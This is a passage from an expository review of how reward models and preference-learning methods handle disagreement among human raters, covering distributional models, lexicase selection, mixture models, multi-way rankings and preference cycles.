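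They also tested whether reward models can identify disputed pairs, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. "Accuracy" is how often the model's choice of the better reply matches an individual rater's.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
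|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-point ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The original training method comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues. It did only a little better than guessing on real disagreements, and it was also much less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model. The original method ignores ties and doesn't distinguish strong preferences from slight ones. Zhang and colleagues' version uses both ties and preference strength, and it accounts for a rater's tendency to judge similar replies alike. The model in the last row predicts how many raters will give a reply each score from 1 to 5, and treats a reply as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s.

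Even that model ranks the pairs correctly only 65% of the time. This is enough to find examples worth reading, but not to decide automatically which labels to trust. As with r², a high score means only that people are likely to disagree, whatever the reason.

The researchers used the five-point model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' replies. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In another six, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt, and it lost in five of the six. A developer who selects chatbots by such scores will discourage them from asking about missing context.

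### Finding the groups behind the conflict

A separate distribution of values for each reply doesn't show whether the same people like two replies. Suppose half of users like replies A and B and dislike C, while the other half like only C. Each reply has the same distribution of values, half high and half low. But a conversation made up of A and B gives half of users nothing they like, while one made up of B and C gives everyone something they like. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, criticise distributional preference learning for losing this information.

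Their alternative is to learn a whole set of reward functions or policies, which should include a good one for each group, without knowing who belongs to which. It uses a procedure called lexicase selection:

1. Create a large set of random candidates.
2. Put the recorded preferences in random order.
3. Keep only the candidates that agree with the first preference. If none do, keep them all.
4. Continue down the list until one candidate is left or the preferences run out, and add a survivor to the next generation.
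5. Repeat from step 2 with new random orders until the next generation is full.
6. Change the new candidates slightly at random and start again from step 2.

When two preferences conflict, the one that happens to be first in the list wins. Because each selection uses a new order, candidates that suit a minority sometimes survive. The researchers proved that the best policy for each group is *Pareto optimal*, which they define as satisfying some recorded preference that no competing policy satisfies. They report that the method outperformed earlier ones on several simulated tasks and on detecting jailbreaks.

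The proof assumes no noise. Suppose the data contain 100 labels about light doors, 95 in favour of opening and 5 mistakenly in favour of waiting, and the only candidates are "open" and "wait". The first label in the list decides which candidate survives, so "wait" survives 5% of the time. It would survive just as often if 5% of overseers really wanted the robot to wait. A developer who wants to protect minorities could therefore end up preserving rater errors.

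*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes recent mixture models that alternate between guessing each person's hidden type and training a policy for each type. The Dawid-Skene algorithm uses the same kind of alternating calculation to find raters' blind spots.

To assign people to types, the learner needs several labels from each person. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer reply to one prompt and 60% prefer the longer reply to another. If they are the same people, 60% of raters prefer the longer reply both times, but if the two choices are unrelated, only 36% do. The learner can't distinguish these cases using an anonymous dataset with one label per person.

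Groups are also useful only if the hidden context lasts. When it does, a new user can answer a few questions and the system can pick the policy that fits. This doesn't work for the robot, because the weight of one closed door is unrelated to the weight of the next.

### Why pairs of replies may not be enough

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that comparisons of two replies can't identify a mixed population, while rankings of three replies can. An invented example shows why the third reply helps. Consider three populations choosing between short, medium and long replies:

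- In one, half of the people rank short over medium over long, and the other half have the reverse order.
- In another, half rank medium over short over long, and the other half have the reverse order.
- In the last, everybody chooses at random.

In all three populations, people split evenly on every comparison of two replies. If we instead ask them to pick a favourite from all three replies, nobody in the first population picks the medium reply and nobody in the second picks the short one, while the random choosers pick each a third of the time. So a three-way question can sometimes separate noise from context without repeats. It fails when all six possible rankings are equally common in a population, because that population would also pick each reply a third of the time.

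Forcing raters to choose can also create conflict. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* considers raters who have no preference but must pick a reply anyway. If 70% of the answers favour A, the other 30% may be slips or the views of a firm minority. Or perhaps only 40% of raters prefer A, while the other 60% don't care and split evenly. The paper proves that anonymous forced choices are compatible with all three explanations. If the explanations call for different responses, no test based on such data can be right more than half the time in the worst case.

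Letting raters answer "no preference" shows how many don't care, but it doesn't replace asking the same rater again. In simulations, a learner could reliably tell noise, lasting disagreement and lack of preference apart only when it had both kinds of data. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds the moral concern that a forced answer from someone undecided may not deserve as much weight as a firm one, although both are recorded the same way.

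Knowing a little about the raters can improve training even if the learner never identifies their types. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward across user types, but they derived an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second label from the same person. A different correction finds the best policy exactly if every user type gives feedback on each comparison. However, it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they proved that no correction of this kind can use the rest. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type.

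### When more detail exposes a cycle

A reward model that can tell more replies apart may resolve more conflicts, but the extra detail can also expose conflicts that no single reward function can fit, as Dong, Yu and Poupart proved in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (June 2026).

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank the same three replies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best a reward model can do is give all three replies the same score and predict an even split.

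Dong and colleagues measure how far a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, and show that the excess has exactly two parts:

excess loss = error from treating different replies as the same + error from forcing the rest into one ranking

In the example, a model that distinguishes all three replies has an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it from forcing a ranking. If the model can't distinguish A from C, the excess loss is the same but comes entirely from merging them. The merged reply ties with B, so the comparisons no longer show a cycle.

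Their theorem gives a minimum for the total:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ² / 2) × P

Here e is the average squared difference between the true win rates and the ones that remain after merging. P is a weighted frequency of cycles in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least a chosen margin δ, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)). The theorem assumes that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, and that the reward model's predictions are no more extreme than the win rates it can distinguish. If richer representations keep all the detail of simpler ones, e can only fall as the representation grows, and a lower bound on P can only rise.

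The researchers tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the representation grew, the error from merging fell and the error from forcing a ranking rose. The total error was often lowest at a medium size, and they conclude that the best size depends on the dataset.

However, a model with a richer representation can always ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so with unlimited data, complete training and no limits on the scores, its total loss can't be higher. Where the total loss rose in the experiments, something else must have contributed, such as incomplete training. In the DPO tests, the researchers evaluated a fixed policy instead of training one for each size. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect that more detail will leave some conflict unexplained, but a weak reason to remove detail.

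Cycles are also evidence about the cause of a conflict. If all raters shared one ranking and made mistakes less than half the time on each pair, the majority would follow that ranking and no cycle would form. With a hundred answers per pair, majorities of two thirds are more than three standard errors from an even split, so a cycle of that size is very unlikely to be chance. It suggests that groups of raters have different rankings, or at least that their mistakes follow a pattern. The absence of a cycle does not establish the cause, since a choice with only two options, such as opening a door or waiting, can never produce one.

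The extra detail in the theorem describes the replies, not the raters. Recording which group each rater belongs to would remove the cycle in the example, because each group ranks the replies consistently.
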